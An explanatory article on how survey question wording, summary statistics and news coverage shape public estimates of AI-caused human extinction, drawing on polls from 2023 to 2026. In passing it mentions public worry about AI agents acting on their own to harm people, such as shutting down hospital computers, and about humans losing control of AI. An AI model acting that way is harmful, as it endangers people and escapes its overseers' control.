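# Public estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, and how the question shapes the answer

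## What surveys of AI extinction ask, and what their numbers mean

Pollsters ask the public in different ways about the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. Some ask how worried people are, some have them pick the most likely causes of extinction from a list, and some ask for the chance as a number. The results often appear alongside estimates from AI researchers and forecasters, nicknamed p(doom), for "probability of doom". Those estimates reached a far larger audience in September 2026. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, and that many people saw odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher for an AI catastrophe for the first time.

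The public's estimates depend heavily on the form of the question. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the most extreme case. It describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 forecasters estimate long-run threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. The institute also surveyed college graduates. When they gave the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 2%. When respondents from the same sample saw examples of rare events and then gave the chance of the same outcome by the same date as "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the two medians differ by a factor of 600,000.

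### Seven kinds of question

The table sets out the main kinds of question, in shortened wordings.

| Kind of question | Short example | What it can yield | What it cannot yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of worry | "How concerned are you that AI will end the human race?" (very, somewhat, not very, not at all) | The share of people at each level of worry | A probability |
| Verbal level of risk | "How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity?" (moderate, significant, almost certain) | The share of people who choose each phrase | The number that each person has in mind |
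| Choosing threats from a list | "Which of these are most likely to cause human extinction? Pick up to three." | A ranking of threats | The likelihood of any threat on the list |
| Naming threats unprompted | "Name three things that could end humanity in the next 100 years." | The share of people to whom AI occurs | The views of people who would take AI seriously if asked |
| Typed percentage | "There is a __ percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100." | A probability from each person | In practice, much detail below 1% |
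| One-in-X answer | "There is a 1-in-__ chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100." | A probability from each person, however small | A figure that readers can safely set beside typed percentages |
| List of numerical options | "Choose the chance: 1 in a million, 1%, 10%, 50% …" | The share of people at each option, and a rough probability | Any probability below the lowest option |

Questions about worry measure a feeling that depends on both how likely an outcome seems and how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sincerely say she is "very concerned" because everyone's life is at stake. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, but these figures can't be converted into a probability. These questions are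 better at tracking change, provided the wording stays the same. The polling company YouGov asked Americans in 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, then repeated the question and reported in 2025 that concern had risen since March of that year.

People can also believe that extinction from AI is likely without worrying much about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% called extinction from AI likely. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

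When people pick from a list of threats, their answers show how they compare the dangers but not how large they think each one is. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16% of American adults chose robots or AI when they could pick up to three causes of extinction, against 55% for nuclear war and 22% for a meteor or asteroid. The shares for all the named causes and "other" add up to 208%, or about two picks per person, so a war scare could lead some people to pick nuclear war instead of AI without changing their opinion of AI.

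The result changes again when respondents are not given a list of causes. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9% of the British public would name AI, whereas about 17% picked it from a list in a 2023 YouGov poll. Climate change was named more often without a list (58%) than with one (38%). Part of that increase arose because nearly everyone who wrote answers gave three, while people with a list tended to tick two. But this should have raised the figure for AI too, so it cannot explain why that figure was lower. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly. They also point out that naming AI shows only that a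 person sees it as a possible cause, not how likely they think it is.

### A share of people is not a probability

The most common misreading of these polls is to mistake a percentage of people for a percentage chance of extinction. In September 2026 the news site Politico published a poll in which, as Talking Points Memo noted in *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would end the species. That figure combines the 26% who chose "moderate", the 20% who chose "significant" and the 17% who chose "almost certain", according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Talking Points Memo gave the share correctly but introduced the poll as one about "the odds" of extinction, which makes it easy to mistake the result for a 63% risk.

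The share of people who see at least a moderate risk of extinction can be the same even when their average estimates of its probability are very different. Suppose 63% of people think the chance is 1% and call that a moderate risk, while the other 37% think it is zero. The average estimate is 0.63%. If the same 63% instead think the chance is 90%, the average is about 57%. A poll that asked only whether people saw at least a moderate risk would report 63% in both cases. If everyone put the chance at 63%, the poll would presumably report 100%.

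*The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (80,000 Hours, 2023) cites an estimate by Toby Ord, an adviser to 80,000 Hours, that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about one in a million. The 22% of Americans who picked an asteroid from YouGov's list may agree with him, since they could think the chance is tiny and still rank it above a solar flare or an alien invasion. YouGov's question also set no deadline, and over a long enough period even a rare impact becomes likely.

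### What a probability of extinction means

For dice, a probability corresponds to a record: over many throws, a six comes up about one time in six. Humanity has never gone extinct, so no such record exists, and a number for extinction by AI has to express something else, namely how strongly a person believes that it will happen. Philosophers call this a degree of belief. To find her own, a person can imagine an urn of 100 balls, some of them black, and ask whether extinction by 2100 seems more or less likely than drawing a black ball at random. If she cannot choose between them when two of the balls are black, her degree of belief is 2%. To arrive at 1 in 30 million she would need an urn with 30 million balls and a single black one. (Bets, the usual way of testing a degree of belief, are of little use here, since nobody could collect on extinction.)

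Probably few respondents do anything like this. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 survey of 395 Americans about extinction from any cause, 49 people said without prompting that they rarely or never thought about the subject. Rethink Priorities, a research group that has polled Americans on AI, cautions that people who answer in probabilities may not understand well what the different values imply.

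A probability estimate also needs a clearly defined event. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers gave their probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which also covers futures in which people survive. One participant, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen or make clear what the AI in its scenarios could do and when. His complaint applies at least as much to polls of the public, where one respondent may picture a machine uprising and another a nuclear war that began with a software fault, yet their answers are averaged together.

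### Median, mean, mode and order of magnitude

Pollsters can summarize numerical answers by their *median* (the middle answer when ranked), their *mean* (the ordinary average) or their *mode* (the most common answer), and for extinction the choice matters a great deal. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked US adults for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a mean of 26%, a median of 15% and a mode of about 1%. A journalist could use the same survey to report that Americans put the risk at one in four or at one in a hundred. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution.

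The mean is highest because a minority of respondents give very large answers. If 99 people out of 100 answer 0.0001% and one answers 50%, the mean is about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times what the other 99 said. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 16%, the median was 5% and the mode was zero. The 13% of respondents who answered 50% or more contributed at least 6.5 percentage points to that mean.

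A few large answers barely affect the median, but it can still vary widely between similar samples. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes several studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017, in which people chose the chance of extinction within 50 years from eighteen numerical options. The means stayed between 11% and 18%, but the medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. Both extremes came from samples of over 200 people who had read identical wording. A likely reason is that the answers fell into two clumps, one at tiny probabilities and one at 1% and above, with few people in between. When the clumps are about equal in size, a handful of respondents determines which one contains the median.

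Differences like these are easier to compare in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, than in percentage points. For example, 2% is one order of magnitude above 0.2% and two above 0.02%. Greenberg's medians are five orders of magnitude apart, and the two medians from the XPT's public survey are almost six apart. The gap between 2% and 1 in 30 million is just under two percentage points, which would hardly show on an ordinary bar chart. But for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, it is the difference between a serious danger and one that most people would ignore in daily life.

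### Who answers

Many of the figures above come from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take online surveys. YouGov has its own panel, while Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website for survey takers. A random sample, by contrast, gives every member of the population a known chance of selection, as when a pollster dials telephone numbers at random.

Panel members differ from the population, and pollsters correct for this by weighting, or counting some respondents more heavily than others. In YouGov's 2025 poll of 1,128 people, the weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one respondent could count almost a hundred times as much as another. Weighting reduces precision. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points, but YouGov states 3.8 with the weighting. That margin covers only random sampling error.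 It rests on the assumption that panel members think like other people of the same age, education and past vote, and it doesn't include the effect of the question's wording. Weighting also cannot add people whom the panel never reaches. Rethink Priorities cites a 2021 estimate that about 7% of US adults never use the internet.

Some surveys of "the public" sample a narrower group. The XPT's public survey covered college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. Its two medians therefore may not apply to a whole country. The makeup of the sample doesn't explain why the medians differ, because both came from the same sample.

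### Testing answers that no outcome can check

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days can check the forecasts by counting the wet days. Estimates of the chance of human extinction can't be checked this way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check them, and if humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence for one estimate over another. Someone who estimated a 2% chance of extinction gave survival a probability of 98%, while someone who estimated 1 in 30 million gave it 99.999997%, so survival would favour the smaller estimate by a factor of only 1.02.

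Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies", where a proxy is an earlier event that might stand in for the final outcome. Short-range questions are the obvious candidates. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's forecasters on 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, did about as well overall as specialists in the various risks. The institute also reports, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, that accuracy on the short-range questions was not correlated with beliefs about existential risk. Even among practised forecasters, then, a good record on near events is no reason to prefer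 the high estimates or the low ones, and most members of the public have no such record.

That leaves consistency as the main test, and researchers can check it today. Someone who believes the chance is 2% should also say 1 in 50, and should pick the option nearest to 2% from a list. Her estimate for extinction by AI should not exceed her estimate for extinction from any cause, and her estimate for the next 50 years should not exceed her estimate for the next 100. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a group might say 2% in every format and be badly mistaken about AI. But if a group gives 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another, at least one of those numbers is not what they believed, and most of them may have had no number in mind before somebody asked.

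## Reading polls that answer in words

Most headlines about public fear of AI come from questions that people answer in words. Several American pollsters asked such questions in September and early October 2026, and the figures for human survival reported in the news ranged from 33% to 73%. American opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks. The pollsters asked about different things, and they or the journalists covering them added up the answers differently.

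### The sum behind the 63%

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The well-known 63% is the sum of those who answered "almost certain" (17%), "significant" (20%) and "moderate" (26%). Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* ("Americans believe that AI could destroy humanity") gives the remaining answers: 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% could not answer.

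An editor could have combined these answers in several other ways, each as accurate as the 63%.

| What the headline could claim Americans think | Answers added together | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | Almost certain | 17% |
| The risk is very small or zero | Very small, none | 22% |
| The risk is significant or worse | Almost certain, significant | 37% |
| The risk is moderate at most | Moderate, very small, none | 48% |
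| The risk is at least moderate | Almost certain, significant, moderate | 63% |
| There is at least some risk | Every answer except none | 78% |

"37% of Americans see a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity, or worse" would have been a fair headline. So would "Nearly half of Americans see a moderate risk at most", which leaves the opposite impression. Moving the cut-off from "moderate" to "significant" changes the result by 26 percentage points, about twelve times the poll's stated margin of error of 2.2 points. (That margin is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 2,064 people, so it apparently makes no allowance for weighting.)

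The difference between 37% and 63% comes from the people who chose "moderate", which was the middle answer and the most popular one. People without a firm opinion often choose a middle option, so some of those who chose "moderate" may have meant little more than "I'm not sure". The scale also has no option between "very small" and "moderate", so someone who thinks the risk is small, but not very small, has to pick one or the other. If she picks "moderate", she is counted in the 63%.

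The total of 100% includes the 15% who could not answer. If Politico had calculated percentages only from those who gave an opinion, the 63% would have become 74% and the 37% would have become 44%, without anyone changing their mind. Many of those who could not answer may follow the news less, so it would be a mistake to treat them as unworried. On the same poll's question about pausing AI development, 22% of all adults did not know, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters in the breakdown that The Blaze published. People who voted for neither candidate must therefore have been more likely to say they didn't know, and the same may be true of the question about humanity.

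The choice of cut-off also affects how divided the two parties look. The share choosing "almost certain" was 17% among each candidate's voters, and The Blaze told its readers that both sides had the same fear. Adding those who chose "significant" brings the shares to 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters. The Express Tribune reports that 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. The Blaze's three figures for Harris voters add up to 72%, and rounding can explain only about one point of the two-point difference, so at least one of the published numbers is probably wrong.

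### How the result changed in the retelling

The news reports about this poll contain most of the errors a reader is likely to meet elsewhere. Some are small. The Express Tribune's article correctly opens by reporting that a majority see "at least a moderate risk", but the line under its headline says about two-thirds of respondents warn of "moderate risk", which drops "at least" and rounds 63% up to two-thirds.

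*ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, reports that a third of respondents rated the risk as "moderate", but the share was 26%. It also reports that 70% of Harris voters chose "moderate", although that figure combines "moderate" with the two stronger answers. Someone who read only this article would conclude that most Harris voters held a middling view, when 43% of them had chosen a stronger answer.

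Other outlets changed what people had expressed. Politico's respondents judged the size of a risk, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported terror. Landymore also wrote that respondents saw at least a "moderate" *chance* of destruction, though the poll had asked about *risk*. The words differ because "risk", like worry, can also reflect how bad an outcome would be. A person might well call a 1% chance of extinction a moderate risk but would be unlikely to call it a moderate chance.

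Reports differed even on the 17% at the top of the scale. The Blaze wrote that they believed AI "will almost certainly" destroy humanity, while Landymore wrote that they were almost certain it "could". Someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity and still think it almost certainly won't. Interfax gave the most complete set of percentages, but placed them beneath a line stating that more than half of Americans were sure AI could destroy humanity, which is very different from seeing a moderate risk.

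Readers can catch nearly all of these errors by finding the percentage for each answer and its label. If an article gives only a total, they can't tell whether most of it came from the strongest answer or the mildest.

### Concern about what could happen

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 US adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. It published the results on 30 September. Besides the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned, 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all, leaving about 2% without an opinion.

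The Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents to judge whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This wording makes the idea easy to accept. "Future" sets no deadline, "could" and "potentially" require only that the threat be possible, and a threat to survival can pass without anyone dying. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand can agree as readily as someone who puts it at 90%. A future asteroid could also potentially threaten human survival, but hardly anyone would read agreement with that statement as a forecast of an impact.

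A similar wording produced a similar result three years earlier. In July 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, had YouGov question 1,001 voters. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that about three in four believed AI "could eventually" pose a threat to the existence of the human race. In the same poll, 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. The shares are high partly because it is hard to say that something could never happen.

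Headlines tend to drop the cautious words. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) changed Quinnipiac's "concerned" to "fear" and left out "potentially". Of the 73% who were concerned, nearly half (35% of all respondents) were only somewhat concerned.

They may also have had different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. So the 73% doesn't measure how many Americans worry mainly about machines escaping human control, even though the university introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

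The way people register their concern also matters. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 US adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to select all that applied. In that poll, 47% selected "concerned" and 54% selected "cautious". Quinnipiac's share for concern about human survival was 26 points higher than YouGov's for concern about AI in general, though one would expect the narrower worry to be less common. Warnings during September may have raised concern between the two polls. Another likely reason is that Quinnipiac asked people directly how concerned they were, and answering "somewhat" takes less conviction than picking "concerned" from a list that also offers "cautious" and "curious".

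YouGov surveyed 2,051 people for CBS News from 16 to 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is no evidence about extinction, because an AI agent that shut down a hospital's computers on its own would harm people without endangering the species. Salvanto, the network's director of surveys, presented the results in a video titled *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*. That title turns the worry into a prediction, but people often worry about things they don't expect, as nervous passengers do about plane crashes.

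In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in October, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Ipsos used its KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits by drawing postal addresses at random, so the sample is more likely to represent the country than one from an opt-in panel. The closest match in Politico's poll is the 37% who chose "significant" or "almost certain". The two polls may well have found much the same opinion, even though Politico's headline figure of 63% is 30 points higher.

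It is still unclear how likely people think a "high risk" is. In the same poll, 34% saw a "big chance" that AI would make everyday tasks easier, almost the same as the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Perhaps a third of Americans do think there is a big chance of extinction, but it seems more likely that many people chose "high risk" partly because extinction would be so terrible, and would give a much lower answer if asked only how likely it is.

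### Earlier questions and the pull towards agreement

An answer can also depend on what the pollster asked beforehand. An earlier question may bring a subject to mind, or commit people to a principle they then feel bound to apply. In a 1948 experiment, the survey researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters from other countries. A little over a third said yes when this question came first, but nearly three-quarters did when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Most people had just endorsed access for American reporters and found it awkward to refuse the same access to Communist ones.

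Something similar could affect polls about extinction. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race. 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. They had already answered two other questions about AI, so the subject was fresh in their minds. Those questions may have raised their concern, lowered it or made no difference.

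A large sample doesn't rule out an effect from question order, because the margin of error doesn't account for such effects. If the earlier questions raised concern by five points among 20,000 people, they would do the same among 200,000. To measure the effect, YouGov would need to run a split-sample experiment, asking a random half of the respondents the extinction question first.

People also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. Agreeing is polite, and it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. The problem is greatest when the question presents only one side, as in "Do you agree that AI threatens humanity?" Asking people to choose between two opposing statements reduces the problem, since either choice means agreeing with something.

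Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 53% of Americans in a Yahoo and YouGov poll called it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI, and 60% that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change. If the percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 13% of them must have thought it likely both that AI would destroy humanity and that it would help solve such problems, because 53% and 60% add up to 113%.

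Majorities called both the good outcome and the bad ones likely, and they may have meant exactly that, since an AI capable of curing cancer might also be capable of killing everyone. But acquiescence would produce the same pattern. A pollster could test for this by asking a random half of the sample how likely humanity is to *survive* AI, and the other half how likely AI is to destroy it. If 70% of the first half thought survival likely and 53% of the second half thought destruction likely, some people would evidently be accepting whichever outcome they were shown.

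In the poll of registered voters that Jain reported, 27% said human extinction because of AI was likely, about half the figure from Yahoo and YouGov. The gap may come from acquiescence, from differences in the populations polled, or from the wording. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", since it could also mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of what makes life human. We can't tell from the published percentages how much each factor contributed.

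### Why only a repeated question shows a trend

Comparing polls from different years does not show whether public fear has risen or fallen, because even polls from the same year disagree. In May 2023, between YouGov's April poll and the think tank's July poll, Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,415 US adults online. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports that 61% believed AI could threaten civilization.

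| Poll | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Believe AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, July 2023 | Believe AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | About 75% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Call extinction because of AI likely | 27% |
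| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | See at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | See a high risk of human extinction due to AI | 33% |

The three polls from 2023 came within about four months of each other, but their results differ by almost 30 points. A writer could therefore choose real polls that show fear rising from 46% in 2023 to 73% in 2026, or falling from 75% to 33%. Gizmodo reported the Reuters/Ipsos result as a sign that Americans' concern was growing, though a single poll can't show change over time.

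Measuring a trend requires asking the same question at different times. YouGov did this for a period with its question about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac University (2026) also publishes tables of repeated questions, with each wording above its dated results. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would lead to fewer job opportunities, more, or about the same number, the share expecting fewer rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Because the wording stayed the same, the 14-point rise is good evidence that opinion changed.

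Quinnipiac also asked again whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In late September 53% expected more harm, which the university described as little changed from the end of March. The alarming news of September apparently did little to change this broader judgement. But the question was about daily life, so fear for human survival may still have risen.

A clean comparison between two polls requires the same answer options as well as the same wording, because adding a "don't know" option can draw people away from every other answer. Moving the question within the survey, switching from telephone calls to online forms, or polling all adults instead of registered voters can also change the result. For example, repeating YouGov's 2023 question without the two questions before it would not give a clean comparison, even if the wording were identical.

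Differences between groups within a poll are a little easier to compare across years. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 believed that AI threatened humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters. Politico's poll of 2026 found the reverse, with 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk. In the Ipsos poll of October 2026, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, by 40% to 24%.

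A change of wording that raised or lowered everyone's answers equally would not change the order of the parties. The reversal therefore suggests that the politics of the issue did change, plausibly because President Trump had by then dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax". The reversal is weaker evidence than a repeated question would provide, because wording can affect the parties differently. For instance, one party's voters might respond more strongly to "civilization" and the other's to "risk". Trump's 2020 and 2024 voters are also not all the same people.

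### AI alone and AI among other dangers

All the polls in the table asked people to judge AI on its own. AI looks much less prominent when people consider it alongside other dangers. In YouGov's 2023 poll, where people could pick up to three causes of extinction from a list, 55% picked nuclear war and only 17% picked AI.

A low share for AI on such a list is consistent with a high share when people judge AI alone. A woman might see a moderate risk from AI but a greater one from nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. Asked about AI alone, she would be among Politico's 63%. Given YouGov's list, she would use her three choices on the other risks. AI's share also depends on how the list divides those risks. If the pollster split "nuclear war" into "a deliberate nuclear war" and "an accidental nuclear war", some people would choose both, and AI would probably lose a few votes.

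The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, by contrast, asked respondents to rate each danger separately, so they could call all of them high. Every danger on the list was a possible result of AI's growth. Extinction came well behind hacking of secure computer systems, which 73% called a high risk, the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and growing economic inequality (54%). The poll shows that extinction is not the danger Americans most often associate with AI, but it doesn't measure how AI compares with nuclear war.

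Polls that offer no list give conflicting evidence on whether a list raises the share of people who name AI. Elsey and Moss estimate that only 9% of the British public would name AI unprompted, which suggests that it does. But when the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, asked people to name causes of extinction in their own words, about 24% named AI, more than chose it from YouGov's list.

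Both results can be right. Surveys like these may differ in date, country and recruitment, and news coverage has a particularly strong influence on what people think of unprompted. A month of stories about rogue AI agents could lead more people to write "AI" without making anyone think extinction more likely. For the same reason, unprompted answers are useful for measuring awareness. They are a better way to tell whether a public campaign has reached people than answers chosen from a list that already includes AI.

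The result also depends on the *coding rule* researchers use to decide which written answers count as AI. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 90 write "AI" or "artificial intelligence", another 40 write "robots" or "computers taking over", and 60 write only "technology". A strict rule gives 9%, a looser one 13% and the loosest 19%. An answer such as "a nuclear war started by a machine" could count as AI, as nuclear war or as both. Two research teams could therefore report very different levels of awareness from the same answers, so anyone comparing 9% with 24% needs to see both rules first.

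## Reading polls that ask for a percentage

When a poll asks for a percentage, the pollster doesn't have to guess what people mean by "moderate". Anyone can average and compare the answers, though they are often less exact than they look. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The public put the chance that AI would cause a major harm event by the end of 2050 at 35%, well below the median expert's 62% and the median superforecaster's 70%.

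The 35% is an estimate for events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so it is not an estimate of extinction.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked about extinction together with severe disempowerment, assuming that AI development goes ahead unimpeded. But all 89 respondents had chosen to attend a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. For percentages meant to represent a whole country, a June 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities is still worth close study. Rethink Priorities was still citing its median of 15% when it published its British results in 2024.

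### The survey of June 2023

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities recruited 2,503 US adults through Prolific and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered the questions and passed two attention checks, which test whether a person is reading. The invitation described the survey only as being about current attitudes, so people with strong views on AI had no special reason to take part. Respondents gave their opinion of a statement by the non-profit Center for AI Safety that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They also reported how much they worried about AI in daily life and estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

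The published figures are estimates for all US adults, not a simple count of the answers. The researchers modelled how answers varied with characteristics such as age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then used the model to predict the answers of each kind of person, and weighted the predictions by how many such people live in the United States. A different weighting, which also accounted for how often people use the internet, gave nearly the same results.

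The median answer was 15%, the mean was 26% and the most common answer was about 1%. The researchers used a separate model to estimate that 13% of adults would answer exactly zero, with a range of 11.1% to 14.6%. The last two figures are hard to reconcile exactly. If 1% was literally the most common answer, more than 13% of people must have given it, but "about 1%" may instead describe the peak of a smooth curve that combines several low answers.

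In the same survey, an estimated 68% of adults worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their everyday lives. Since half the population put the chance of extinction at roughly 15% or more, at least 18% of adults must have done both (68% + 50% − 100%). Their answers could be consistent, because many respondents will be dead by 2100 and people rarely spend their days thinking about distant dangers, even ones they believe in. Still, 15% is about a one-in-seven chance that everyone dies within the lifetime of children already born. Some people who gave such a number had probably not thought much about what it implied.

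### Why the April survey gave a different picture

Seven weeks earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked Americans to rate the likelihood of extinction from AI in words, and an estimated 66% considered it "not at all likely". In June, when asked for a percentage, only 13% of adults said zero, and half said 15% or more. The difference might suggest that asking for a number led people to report a substantial risk that they would otherwise have dismissed.

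But the deadline also changed. The April questions covered extinction within the next 10 years and within the next 50, according to *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023). The June question ran to 2100, 77 years away. Whichever April question the 66% belongs to, the June question covered a period at least 27 years longer.

In April, when the answer options were the same for both periods, an estimated 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The longer period in June would therefore have raised some answers even if Rethink Priorities had kept the verbal scale.

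How much of the gap the question format could explain depends on whether the 66% refers to the next 50 years or the next 10. If it refers to 50 years, at most 34% of adults saw any real likelihood of extinction by 2073, while 50% put the chance by 2100 at 15% or more. The extra 27 years could account for some of that difference, but are unlikely to account for all of it. If the 66% refers to 10 years, the extra time could explain much more.

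A real change in opinion is a less likely explanation, because the surveys found almost no change in worry. Rethink Priorities estimated that 71% of adults worried a little or not at all in April, compared with 68% in June. A randomly chosen adult from June would be more worried than one from April 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The surrounding questions also changed. The June respondents read the CAIS statement, which put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. If they read it before giving their percentage, it may have raised some answers. Only a split-sample experiment with the same deadline and the same preceding questions could isolate the effect of the format.

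One question in the April survey allows a rough check on how people handle percentages. Elsey and Moss asked respondents to estimate what share of Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. A survey can measure this share, unlike the chance of extinction, and theirs put it at 9%. Respondents chose from ranges, from which Elsey and Moss estimated a median guess of 13% and a mean guess of 18%, twice the measured share. Elsey and Moss note that people may have hidden their own fears, in which case 9% was too low and the guesses were more accurate than they look. They also note that people may simply overestimate how worried others are. If so, a minority of high guesses pulled the mean well above the right answer, and the same could have happened in June without anyone being able to tell.

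People's ranking of the dangers is another reason to treat the 15% cautiously. In April, 4% named AI as the most likely cause of extinction, while 42% named nuclear war. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 15%, and thinks nuclear war is more likely to cause it in the same period, is committed to a combined chance of over 30%. Some people may believe that, but in the 2018 survey that asked Americans about extinction from any cause within 100 years, the median answer was 5%.

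### A hundred invented answers

The same set of answers can have a median of 15%, a mean of 26% and a most common answer of 1%, as in this invented example with 100 respondents. The last column shows how many percentage points each group adds to the mean.

| Answer | People | Running total | Points added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 | 13 | 0.0 |
| 1% | 20 | 33 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 8 | 41 | 0.4 |
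| 10% | 8 | 49 | 0.8 |
| 15% | 6 | 55 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 10 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 35% | 8 | 73 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 14 | 87 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 5 | 92 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 4 | 96 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 4 | 100 | 4.0 |

The median answer among the 100 people was 15%, and the mean was 25.9%. The 27 people who answered 50% or more account for 18.8 percentage points of the mean, or nearly three quarters of it. Fifty-nine people put the chance at 10% or higher, and a third put it at 1% or lower.

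AI researchers' answers have this lopsided shape too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers answered the question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the mean, was 23 points. A symmetrical bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put many answers below zero. Rethink Priorities therefore advises against describing such answers by a mean and a standard deviation.

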